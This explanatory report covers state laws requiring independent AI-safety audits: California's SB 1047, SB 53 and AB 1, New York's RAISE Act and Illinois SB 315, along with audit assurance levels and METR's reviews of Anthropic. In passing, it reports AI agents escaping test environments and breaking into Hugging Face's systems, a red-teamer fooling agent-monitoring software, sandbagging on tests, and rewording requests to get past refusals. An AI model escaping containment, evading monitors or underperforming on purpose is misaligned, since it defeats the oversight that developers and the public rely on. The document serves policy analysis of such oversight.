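# Independent AI safety audits as a condition of a state licence, and the state center that would oversee them

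## What is being proposed and how it came up

Under an audit-based licence for artificial intelligence, a state forbids a company to develop, release or sell certain AI systems until an independent auditor has examined them. Most proposals also include a new public body with technical staff, which would write the standards, oversee the auditors and perhaps test some models. No US state had such a licence as of December 8, 2026, though several have passed or considered laws that contain parts of one.

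Suppose a company finishes training a new general-purpose model in March and wants to sell access to it in California from May. Under current law, the company must publish a plan for managing the most serious risks and, by the day of release, a report on the new model. It can then start selling without anyone outside the company having examined the model. Under an audit-based licence, the company would first need the state's permission, which it could get only after an approved auditor had examined the model, or the company's handling of it, and reported back. If the auditor found a serious problem in April, the company would have to delay the May launch, and selling anyway would be unlawful even if the model never hurt anyone.

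### The main terms

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Legislators usually identify these companies by the computing power used to train their models and by their revenue or spending. California's main statute in the field, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), took effect in January 2026. It applies to anyone who trains, or starts to train, a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Its heavier duties apply to "large frontier developers", those that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting affiliates, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) explained in its September 2025 analysis of the bill. Very few companies qualify, and Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, a news report from the same month,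 named Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

Catastrophic risk has a narrower meaning in these laws than in everyday speech. Under SB 53, it is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting with no meaningful human supervision in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Harms on a smaller scale, such as a hiring tool turning away older applicants or a chatbot encouraging one teenager to self-harm, fall outside the definition and are left to other laws.

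A safety framework is a developer's own published plan for finding and reducing catastrophic risks. SB 53 requires a large developer to explain, among other things, what thresholds it uses to decide whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what precautions it then takes, and how it protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The developer must follow the plan, but the state sets no standard for how good the plan has to be.

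An evaluation tests what a model can or will do, such as whether it can find and exploit a flaw in a bank's software or whether it tries to switch off its own monitoring. An audit is broader. The auditor compares a developer's claims, systems or practices with stated criteria, and must be independent of the developer and its customers. The evidence may include evaluation results, internal records and interviews with staff.

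A licence is permission to do something that would be unlawful without it, and a licence condition is a requirement for getting or keeping that permission. Most existing AI law simply imposes a legal duty. A developer that breaches the duty owes a penalty, but its business remains lawful.

### Two audit clauses in California

The first of these bills to attract national attention was SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), which State Senator Scott Wiener wrote and both houses passed in August 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models to hire an outside auditor every year from January 1, 2026. The auditor would have seen unredacted documents, assessed the developer's internal controls and compliance with the act, and signed a report. The developer would have published a redacted copy and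 given the state Attorney General the full version on request. Auditors who intentionally or recklessly broke the audit rules could have faced civil penalties. The bill would also have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models inside the state government.

SB 1047 would separately have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", a category close to what SB 53 now treats as catastrophic. The developer would have assessed the model before release, but the auditor would have come only once a year, and the developer's signed statement of compliance was due up to 30 days after launch. A company could therefore have released a model that no auditor had seen. The text that the legislature passed did not require an audit before each release, although a summary the following July by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025)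 could be read to mean that it did, since it described the safeguards as "subject to third-party auditing, before releasing the models".

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In his veto message, he accepted that developers must adopt safety protocols but objected to a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He then convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report recommended third-party assessments, among other things.

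Wiener's next bill was SB 53. The committee's July 2025 amendments to it would have required large developers to undergo a yearly third-party audit starting in 2030, a date chosen to give what the committee called the nascent industry of AI auditors time to grow. This requirement was weaker than the one in SB 1047, which would have had auditors check developers against duties set by the statute, including a duty of reasonable care. An auditor under SB 53 would have checked whether a developer followed a plan it had written for itself, so a company with a weak plan could have passed by following it.

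Legislators removed even that clause in early September, less than two months after it was added, along with much else. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said they did this "to address opposition concerns". In the same round of changes, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. In *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) attributed the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry. Newsom signed the amended bill at the end of the month.

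SB 53 as enacted still mentions outside examiners, but only in its disclosure requirements. A large developer must describe its approach to using third parties and report how far third-party evaluators were involved in assessing each new model, and it may report that none were involved. The Attorney General enforces the act by seeking civil penalties, but must first learn of a breach. Transformer judged that, without audits, catching a developer that ignored its own plan would depend almost entirely on whistleblowers.

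### New York and Illinois

New York's bill had a similar history. Assemblymember Alex Bores drew on SB 1047 in writing the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, which he introduced in March 2025. MultiState's *The RAISE Act* (2025), an analysis by a firm that tracks state legislation, describes an early text under which large developers had to hire third-party auditors to verify compliance and send a report to the Attorney General each year. Bores listed outside review of the safety plan among four things he considered "the bare minimum". The act New York eventually adopted has no audit requirement and relies on published frameworks and incident reports. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, describes the laws in California, New York and Illinois as sharing a core of transparency, safety frameworks and incident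 reporting.

Illinois added an audit to that core. SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. A developer that fails to comply faces a penalty, but no licence depends on the audit's result.

### Why the idea came back in California

By the summer of 2026 Anthropic, one of the companies that such a law would bind, was asking for something close to a licence. In 2024 it had written that it expected third-party testing to become a legal requirement eventually, but that nobody yet knew what design would work. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared frontier models to airplanes and proposed mandatory testing and auditing, with the government able to block or reverse the release of a model that fell short. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026) quoted both statements in its July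 analysis of a new bill, SB 813, and noted that California had still not enacted any independent audit requirement.

Then AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. This was the best known of dozens of incidents in which, according to Newsom's office, models had escaped their testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who had chaired the committee throughout, wrote that it was unclear whether any of the incidents met SB 53's threshold for mandatory reporting, and that most of what the public knew about them came from the companies' voluntary accounts.

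Some of that uncertainty goes back to the same September 2025 amendments that removed the outside audit, because they also narrowed the reporting duty. The July draft made a loss of control over a model reportable if it damaged property, but the final version makes it reportable only if someone is injured or killed. An agent that breaks into another company's servers may do a lot of damage without injuring anyone.

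Newsom signed two bills on auditors in September 2026. AB 1405 creates a state registry for AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. SB 813 provides for "independent verification organizations", which are auditors that the state designates to assess AI systems for safety. Neither law requires a frontier developer to hire an auditor. That month he also ordered state agencies to draw up new safety rules. The order revived parts of a bill he had vetoed two years before, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reported that California and dozens of countries wanted mandatory audits while lawmakers were still learning about their pitfalls.

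On November 18, the agencies responded with recommendations, which the office of the Governor of California published in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They recommended that the state set baseline safety standards for all AI companies, require independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment, and take the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The recommendations are a major change from the 2024 veto, although they have no legal force of their own.

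Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1 on December 7, 2026, the first day of the new legislative session. According to her *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), the bill would require developers to assess frontier models for catastrophic risk before using them internally as well as before releasing them, and would place state-assigned evaluators with the large developers. The state's Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders, including orders to suspend a model's training, use or release, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *RTFB*, a commentary on the bill's text, that AB 1 lowers the computing threshold for a frontier model to 10^25 operations and contains a section on a California Frontier AI Preparedness Center.

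Lawmakers introduced AB 1 with several companion bills. One, SB 27, would let the state limit the computing power that developers devote to frontier research. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) also reported a Senate package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. All are proposals for 2027, when Newsom will have left office. White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* reported that supporters were already pressing the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, to prioritize them.

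### What exists and what does not

A frontier developer in the United States may have to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, depending on the state. Illinois will require an annual audit from 2028, and California has rules for people who audit AI systems. No state requires a frontier developer to hold a licence that depends on an audit, and Bauer-Kahan's summary of AB 1 does not mention one. Officials would have to issue an emergency order to stop a release under AB 1, whereas a licence requirement would make the release unlawful until the state approved it.

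Of these proposals, the one closest to a licence came from outside the legislature. In January 2026 the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), which gives California's lawmakers nonpartisan fiscal advice, reviewed a proposed ballot initiative for a seven-member California AI Safety Commission. The commission would have reviewed each frontier company's protection plan, issued or revoked an annual certification, certified independent evaluators, and in limited circumstances delayed an expansion of a system's capabilities. The office estimated that this would cost the state tens of millions of dollars a year, mostly covered by fees, assessments and penalties paid by the companies. The scheme may still fall short of a licence, because the office's review mentions fines of up to 20 percent of a company's California revenue, and prison terms for some willful violations, but no general rule that a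 company without a certification must stop work. It is not in force, and two weeks after the November election Newsom's office was still presenting mandatory oversight as a recommendation.

Turning these pieces into a licence raises three questions. The first is how the condition would work, including what the state would forbid and when, and what would happen to a model already on sale if its developer lost the licence. The second is who would do the auditing, given that few people outside the developers have the skills and the developers are the obvious source of the money. The third is what an audit can prove about a model that its own developers do not fully understand.

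## What a third-party AI safety audit is

People in AI use the word "audit" for very different kinds of work. In an older kind, the financial audit, an accountant examines a company's financial statements, compares them with accounting rules, checks a sample of invoices and bank records, and reports whether the statements give a fair picture. Investors can then rely on the report without seeing the invoices themselves.

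That example has the five parts of any audit: a subject, criteria to compare it with, evidence, a conclusion, and someone who relies on the conclusion. In an AI safety audit, the subject might be one model, a written safety framework or a whole company. The criteria might come from the company's own plan, a statute or an industry standard. The evidence comes from tests, records and interviews. State officials, an insurer, or a hospital considering buying the system might rely on the conclusion.

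A company that checks its own work is the first party. A customer that checks its supplier, as a bank might before letting a model handle accounts, is the second party. A third party belongs to neither side. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) does not accept a company's internal audit department as independent, even if it is partly separate from the product teams. Rivals are harder to classify. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, neither was the other's customer, but each had a commercial interest in the other's reputation.

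### Work that resembles an audit

An evaluation tests a model, and its results can serve as evidence in an audit of the developer. Suppose a developer's framework calls for stronger security once a model solves 30 of 40 hacking exercises. If a tester reports that the model solved 31, and the developer kept the old security, an auditor would conclude that the developer had violated its own framework.

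In red-teaming, people deliberately attack a system to find its weak points. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, has done this inside Anthropic. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), one of its researchers, playing the part of a misbehaving model, needed only modest effort to disable or fool the software that Anthropic used to monitor its AI agents. Red-teaming can prove that a system has a weakness, but a failed attack is much weaker evidence that it has none, because a more skilled or more patient attacker might still get through.

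A government inspector has the legal power to demand entry or records, while a private auditor sees only what a contract or statute allows. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) says that the approach behind SB 53 lets government bodies verify companies' claims about risks and their own precautions. Brundage and colleagues would have private firms and nonprofits do most of the examining under public supervision, partly because governments struggle to recruit and keep the necessary experts.

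Certification is a decision, usually yes or no, that follows an audit. An auditor can report that a company's testing is sound but that nobody examined its data centers. A reader who sees only the certificate will not learn that the data centers were left out.

The practice most similar to an audit is peer review of a risk report, in which an outsider judges whether the evidence supports the company's argument that its models are safe. In May 2026, METR reviewed part of a report in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its model Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development (METR, 2026). METR found that the report did not support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse answer options, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because it had other evidence,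 including its own tests of the model. With only Anthropic's report, it would probably have disagreed. An auditor who gathers evidence independently can therefore reach a conclusion that a reviewer limited to the company's report could not.

### Following the plan, meeting a standard, being safe

An auditor might check whether a company followed its own plan, whether it meets a standard somebody else wrote, or whether its system is safe enough. A company can pass one of these checks and fail another, as the example of an invented developer called Larkfield will show.

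Larkfield's framework requires it to test each new model with 200 questions about making biological weapons. If the model answers more than 160 correctly, the company must install filters that block help with making these weapons. The newest model answers 140 correctly, so Larkfield releases it without filters. An auditor checks the records, confirms that the test took place before release and that the score is right, and reports that Larkfield followed its framework.

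Suppose an industry standard requires companies to run such tests on a version of the model that never refuses a question. Larkfield tested the ordinary version, which refused 50 of the 200 questions, and counted each refusal as a wrong answer. The model answered 140 of the other 150 correctly, so it scored 70%. Larkfield fails the standard, and its score is a poor measure of what the model knows.

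To judge whether the model is safe enough, the auditor brings in a biologist, who finds that simply rewording a request gets past most of the model's refusals. The model then corrects the mistakes a novice would make in the laboratory. Larkfield has kept every promise in its plan, but the product it released is dangerous.

A company can misjudge its position under its own rules even when the danger is small. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low. But METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold, which Anthropic's report had put further off.

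The easiest of these things to check is whether a company followed its plan, and the audit clause dropped from SB 53 would have covered only that. If the plan is vague, the check reveals little. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a company that claims only "we thought about safety before deploying this system", which an auditor could confirm without learning anything useful. They want auditors to apply outside standards as well, but acknowledge that nobody has yet agreed on detailed criteria for frontier AI. Safety is even harder to check, because somebody must first decide how much risk is acceptable. An auditor can estimate the chance that Larkfield's model will help a terrorist, but has no special authority to decide how much of that risk the public should bear.

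### The whole company as the subject

*Frontier AI Auditing*, which Brundage wrote with several dozen co-authors from research groups, universities and evaluation organizations, is the most detailed published account of what such audits should involve. It proposes that auditors cover four kinds of risk:

- deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks or weapons development
- unintended behavior, including a model that deletes important files or resists human control
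- failures of information security, such as the theft of model weights or customers' data
- harm that arises from people's relationships with AI systems, such as emotional dependence or encouragement of self-harm

This scope is wider than the catastrophic risk that state laws cover. By the paper's comparison, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act fully cover information security, partly cover misuse and unintended behavior, and leave out harms from people's relationships with AI.

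Brundage and colleagues also argue that an audit should assess the company, because an auditor can assess one model correctly and still misjudge the danger. They call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it can happen. First, a developer has many models, including internal ones with fewer restrictions, and the auditor may see only the safest. Second, the same model can become more dangerous when an engineer loosens a filter or gives it access to a new tool. Third, parts that seem safe separately may be unsafe together, as when a model refuses a harmful request in one conversation but completes it piece by piece over several. Finally, a company may protect its public product but secure its stored weights poorly, and a thief who takes the weights can run the model without the safeguards.

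For these reasons, they would have auditors examine a company's computing hardware and internal decision-making as well as its models. An auditor who knows how much computing power the company has and what it used that power for may notice a large training run that nobody mentioned.

### What auditors need to see

Evaluators usually start with black-box access, which means they send a model questions and read its answers, as a customer would. In late 2025 most outside evaluators had only this kind of access. A refusal may hide an ability, as it did at Larkfield, so evaluators also ask for "helpful-only" versions of the model, which rarely refuse.

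Gray-box access gives an auditor a partial view of the model's workings, such as the reasoning it writes before it answers. With white-box access, an auditor can examine the model's weights and the numerical activity inside it as it runs. White-box access may help auditors detect sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.

To see how a company behaves, an auditor needs training data, records of how the company used its computers, accounts of past incidents, release checklists and meeting minutes. The minutes might show that an executive overruled a safety team's objection to a launch. Interviews matter because practice can differ from written procedures, and an employee may mention a shortcut that appears in no document.

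Developers have good reasons to worry about this much access, because their trade secrets are valuable and some test results on weapons would help people who want to do harm. Brundage and colleagues point to protections used in other industries. Auditors can work on the company's premises and on its laptops, under confidentiality agreements with penalties. The company can divide the work so that no outside team sees everything. When two firms plan a merger, they often give sensitive files to a "clean team" whose members take no part in competitive decisions, and AI auditors could work the same way. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have also tried software that lets each side use the other's secrets in a test without seeing them, though only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

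The auditor also needs to keep its test questions secret from the developer, which could otherwise train its next model on them.

Confidentiality makes an audit harder to check for everyone who relies on it. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR had kept the right to disclose the removal and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material. Readers therefore know how much they are taking on METR's word, but they cannot check the reasoning for themselves.

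### Four levels of assurance

The confidence an audit's conclusion deserves depends on how much the auditor saw. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to express that confidence. The level describes the strength of the examination, not the company's performance, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a developer's safeguards are terrible.

| Level | What the auditor can see | Time | What the auditor still takes on trust | Feasible? (estimate of January 2026) |
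|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Several versions of a model through its interface, its written reasoning, some internal documents, key staff | A few weeks to a few months | Most of what the company states | Yes |
| 2, moderate | Part of the model's inner workings, samples of training data and logs, computing and decision records, staff from several departments | Months at least | That the samples are typical and nobody is actively deceiving the auditor | By mid-2026, with investment |
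| 3, high | Everything about the models, including weights, and any record, process or relevant employee | Several years, with continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Uncertain, perhaps early 2027 |
| 4, very high | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and short-notice visits | Continuous | That nobody has found a wholly new way to cheat | Uncertain, perhaps late 2027 |

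The biggest step is from level 2 to level 3. Up to level 2, an auditor can catch carelessness, such as a skipped test or a favorable result picked out of several, but would probably miss deliberate deception. From level 3 upward, auditors try to catch that too. Level 4 would have to satisfy even a reader who assumes that the company will cheat whenever it can. Brundage and colleagues compare it to the verification of arms control treaties.

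Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible when they wrote, and the dates in the table assume that large investments would begin soon. They estimate that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at level 1, about $1 million or more at level 2, and several million dollars a year above that, though they call these figures very uncertain. These are small sums for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The shortage of qualified people is probably a tighter limit than money, since Brundage and colleagues estimate that the whole specialized workforce is a few hundred people.

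### One claim at two levels

Suppose Larkfield installs its filters and announces that its safeguards "block help with biological weapons." Before testing, an auditor has to establish what this claim means. It could cover one product or all of them, and "block" could mean stopping a curious student or stopping a trained biologist who keeps trying for a month. Say the auditor and Larkfield agree that the claim covers the company's main chatbot and means stopping a skilled person who has a week to try.

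At level 1, the auditor has about three weeks. It asks the model its own secret set of questions with the filters off, to confirm that the model can give answers worth blocking, and then asks them again with the filters on. A small team spends a week trying to get around the filters. The auditor also reads Larkfield's description of the system and interviews the people who run it. If the auditor finds no reliable way around the filters, it can report that result for the version it tested. It accepts, without checking, Larkfield's statements that customers get the same version and that no other product offers the model without filters.

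At level 2, the auditor has months and can check both statements. It checks whether the tested model and the public one are the same system by comparing statistical patterns in their answers. It repeats some of Larkfield's internal tests, removes each safeguard in turn to see what the others catch, and looks for signs that the model is withholding information. Then it reads the decision records and finds that a sales manager exempted 40 pharmaceutical companies from the filters, and that nobody checked who at those companies had the passwords.

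Larkfield's claim about its chatbot is still true, but the people it was meant to reassure would want to know about the exemptions. A level 1 audit would not have revealed the exemptions. Even a level 2 auditor could have missed them if it had sampled the wrong records or Larkfield had hidden the file.

### Which recent reviews count as audits

By these standards, most outside work on frontier models so far has been evaluation rather than auditing. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. Apollo Research, which specializes in deception by AI models, has also run pilots with developers. As far as Brundage and colleagues knew in January 2026, the deepest access in such work had included a model's written reasoning, versions with fewer safeguards,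 some internal documents and one staff interview. The testers learned a good deal about the models but mostly did not measure the companies' conduct against stated criteria.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports come closer. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's claim that two of its models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotaging human work and so contributing to a catastrophe. Brundage and colleagues count this among the first audits at level 1, but three of them work at METR, and in the same paper they write that frontier AI auditing as they define it "does not yet exist". The later reviews had recognizable criteria. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) judged a report on Claude Opus 4.6 on the adequacy of its information and the rigor of its analysis. METR (2026) also published its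 assessment of an earlier draft and explained how the two reviews differed, so readers can see whether Anthropic's revisions changed the verdict.

These reviews narrowly qualify as audits. Each assessed a claim against criteria, drew on non-public evidence and reached a published conclusion. But Anthropic chose the claims and assembled most of the evidence, and none of the reviews supports a conclusion about the company as a whole. The November 2026 review is the strongest example, because METR compared Anthropic's models with a threshold the company had set in advance, had wide access to internal data, and partly disagreed with the company in public.

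METR assessed whole companies in a pilot that began in February 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it their most capable internal models and a wide range of non-public information, so that it could judge whether AI agents working inside the companies might start operating without anyone's knowledge. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies could not veto the final publication, but any of them could have withdrawn silently partway through. METR also sometimes left out unflattering points that it considered neither well supported nor very relevant, and it wrote that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability. The pilot was a risk assessment, broader than any of the reviews above, but it had no standard that a company could fail.

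Anthropic has since gone further than other developers are known to have. In October it began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees work in its offices on company equipment, though Anthropic can still require them to remove some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The consulting firm Accenture is also to supply embedded evaluators, who would watch models during training and follow decisions as staff make them. Such access is closer to level 2 than to level 1. However, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. An audit requires agreed criteria, so embedded evaluation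 does not yet qualify as one.

Some critics would not accept METR as a third party. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR's staff are too few and too close to Anthropic socially, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority they have. If this is right, none of METR's reviews of Anthropic meets the definition, however good they are. METR's willingness to publish unwelcome findings is some evidence of its independence, but Anthropic could still end the arrangement after a finding it disliked.

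SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have each promised the White House that they will hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reported that the pledges are voluntary and set no date by which the auditors must finish. A company might say that it had kept its promise by paying a firm to run a few tests on its newest model, but this would be an evaluation rather than an audit unless the firm also compared the results with stated criteria.

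## The audit as a legal duty: the Illinois law

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, will require the largest frontier developers to hire an outside auditor from 2028. Six companies have so far only promised the White House that they would do this. The act also requires developers to publish a version of the auditor's report.

The bill passed the Senate 52–5 and the House 110–0 in May 2026, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6. Lawmakers wanted to fill a gap left by federal inaction, according to Governing's *Illinois Moves to Become the First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits* (2026). The Senate's Republican leader co-sponsored the bill, and two of the companies it would bind supported it. Anthropic described it as turning what leading labs already did voluntarily into a baseline for all of them. OpenAI hoped Illinois would help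 set a national standard by "reverse federalism", in which states act first and Congress follows. But the Trump administration strongly opposed any state law regulating AI developers, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

### Who must hire an auditor, and from when

The audit duty applies only to large frontier developers, meaning those that exceed both of the thresholds also used in California's SB 53: 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. A startup that trained a frontier model but earned only $200 million would not need an auditor, though it would still have to publish basic facts about each new model and report critical safety incidents. A bank with billions in revenue that buys access to someone else's model has no duties under the act.

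The Illinois law starts in two stages. The act as a whole takes effect on January 1, 2027, when developers must start filing disclosure statements, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. The duties to have a safety framework and to hire an auditor start on January 1, 2028. A company that first qualifies as a large developer after that date, or shortly before it, has 90 days from qualifying before the audit duty applies. Published accounts differ on the start date. MeriTalk, citing the governor's office, gave the 2027 date, while Governing reported that the requirements would begin on the 2028 date.

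The first audit reports may come out much later, because the act requires a developer to "annually retain" an auditor but sets no deadline for the auditor to finish. An auditor who started work in January 2028 would have very little to examine, because the duties to follow a published framework and to hire an auditor begin on the same day. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers run a trial audit before then.

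### What the auditor checks

The auditor checks whether the developer complies with Section 10 of the act. The developer's main duty under that section is to write, publish, implement and follow a safety framework. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds, precautions and security measures that SB 53 also requires, and the risks of the developer using its models internally.

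Section 10 also requires the developer to review its framework every year and, if it makes a material change, to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The developer must publish a transparency report with each new model and regularly send the state a summary of its assessments of risk from internal use. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

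The act limits the audit to Section 10, although Levi and colleagues describe it as covering the act's obligations in general. The duties to report safety incidents and protect whistleblowers are in other sections. An auditor would therefore check whether a developer followed its own procedure for handling incidents, but would not have to check whether it reported each incident to the state within the 72-hour legal limit.

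The auditor's report must include:

- whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10
- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and any recommendations for ensuring compliance in future
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether it has put senior people in charge and given them real authority
- the names of the people who worked on the audit, their conflicts of interest, and how the auditor manages such conflicts
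- the methods the auditor used and the kind of information it reviewed
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results

The act does not define "substantially" or "material", and DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that the act does not define "internal controls" either. If a developer promised twelve tests before release and ran eleven, one auditor might report the missing test as a material deviation and another might leave it out of the report.

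### Access, skill and conflicts of interest

The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the act. The developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and may forbid copying or note-taking.

The access clause does not mention the model itself, its weights or interviews with staff. An auditor could argue that checking a reported test score requires rerunning the test, and the developer could reply that its records are enough. An audit based only on documents would probably not reach even level 1 on the scale that Brundage and colleagues proposed. The report must describe the auditor's methods, so readers should at least be able to tell whether the audit relied only on documents.

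The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. No state office approves auditors in advance, so the developer decides who is competent, and the Attorney General would have to challenge a poor choice afterwards. The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", although no detailed standards or practices exist yet for frontier AI.

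The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other. The developer can pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the audit's result. The act does not expressly stop an auditor from selling the developer other services, auditing it for many years in a row, or letting its staff leave for jobs there.

### What the public and the state can read

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website. It must also send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and to the state's emergency management agency, which administers the act. The developer makes the redactions itself and can remove what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those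 concerns allow.

State officials can request access to the audit report, but the same clause allows redactions. DLA Piper found no provision that explicitly entitles any state body to the full version. Yet the act exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from public records requests, so the Illinois General Assembly seems to have expected that officials would sometimes obtain one, perhaps in a lawsuit.

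Suppose an auditor writes that a developer skipped a promised test of whether its model can help make a nerve agent, and the developer removes the passage on grounds of public safety. Officials would see that something about chemical weapons was missing, but they might not learn that the passage recorded a breach unless the auditor's overall conclusion made it obvious. A developer that removed more than it needed to would be breaking the law, but officials would have trouble proving that without the original.

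### Penalties, and what happens to the model

Only the Attorney General can seek the act's main penalties, which are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A developer can incur them by failing to have the audit done, publishing an incomplete document, making a misleading statement about risk, failing to report an incident, or breaking its own framework. An unfavorable audit report is not itself a violation, though it may contain evidence of one. Unlike California's vetoed SB 1047, the act has no penalties for auditors, even those who sign false reports.

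Under the Illinois act, a large developer must publish its own transparency report by the day it releases a model, but an auditor does not have to have examined the model by then. Audits are annual and are not timed to releases. PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Regulation Requiring Yearly LLM Audits* incorrectly reported, when Pritzker signed the bill, that companies would have to prove their most powerful systems safe before the public could use them. A company could release a model in February, receive a highly critical audit in November, and lawfully keep selling the model while the Attorney General decided whether to sue. The act does not provide for a court order to withdraw it.

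Under Section 18, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the cost of running the law. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts. The section does not mention the audit, and it does not authorize the agency to refuse a statement because of an audit's result. The penalty for operating without a current statement is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year, plus any fees owed.

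Illinois legislators used the wording of a licence condition for a requirement to file a form. If they had also required developers to file a satisfactory audit, they would have created something close to an audit-based licence.

### A weak plan, followed perfectly

Larkfield, the invented developer discussed earlier, released a dangerous model without filters because the model scored 140, below the framework's threshold of 160. The score counted refusals as wrong answers. In this example, Larkfield is large enough for the Illinois law to apply, its framework covers all ten subjects, and it published everything on time.

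An Illinois auditor would have to report that Larkfield had substantially complied, with no deviations to describe. If the executive in charge of the framework had real authority, the assessment of internal controls would probably be favorable too. The auditor would not have to say that the threshold was too high or the test was poor, or bring in a biologist to try to get past the refusals. An auditor who knew about the problem could mention it anyway, but Larkfield could redact the details if publishing them would endanger the public.

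The ban on misleading statements gives the auditor slightly more to examine. If Larkfield's transparency report claimed that the model could not help a novice make a biological weapon, the auditor would have to consider whether the claim was materially misleading. Under the act, Larkfield could defend the claim as made in good faith and reasonable given the test score. That defense would be much weaker if Larkfield repeated the claim after being told about the refusals. But a cautious company could avoid the problem by publishing only the score and the method used to obtain it.

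An auditor could also object if the framework was almost empty. The act defines a framework as documented protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate" catastrophic risks, and a document that only stated good intentions would not meet that definition. Larkfield's framework meets it because it has a test, a threshold and a precaution, even if they are badly chosen.

Larkfield could change the threshold when it became inconvenient. Suppose its next model scores 165. The company could raise the threshold to 180, release the model without filters, and publish the change and a justification three weeks later, within the 30 days allowed. The auditor would check that the justification appeared on time, but would not have to judge whether it was sound.

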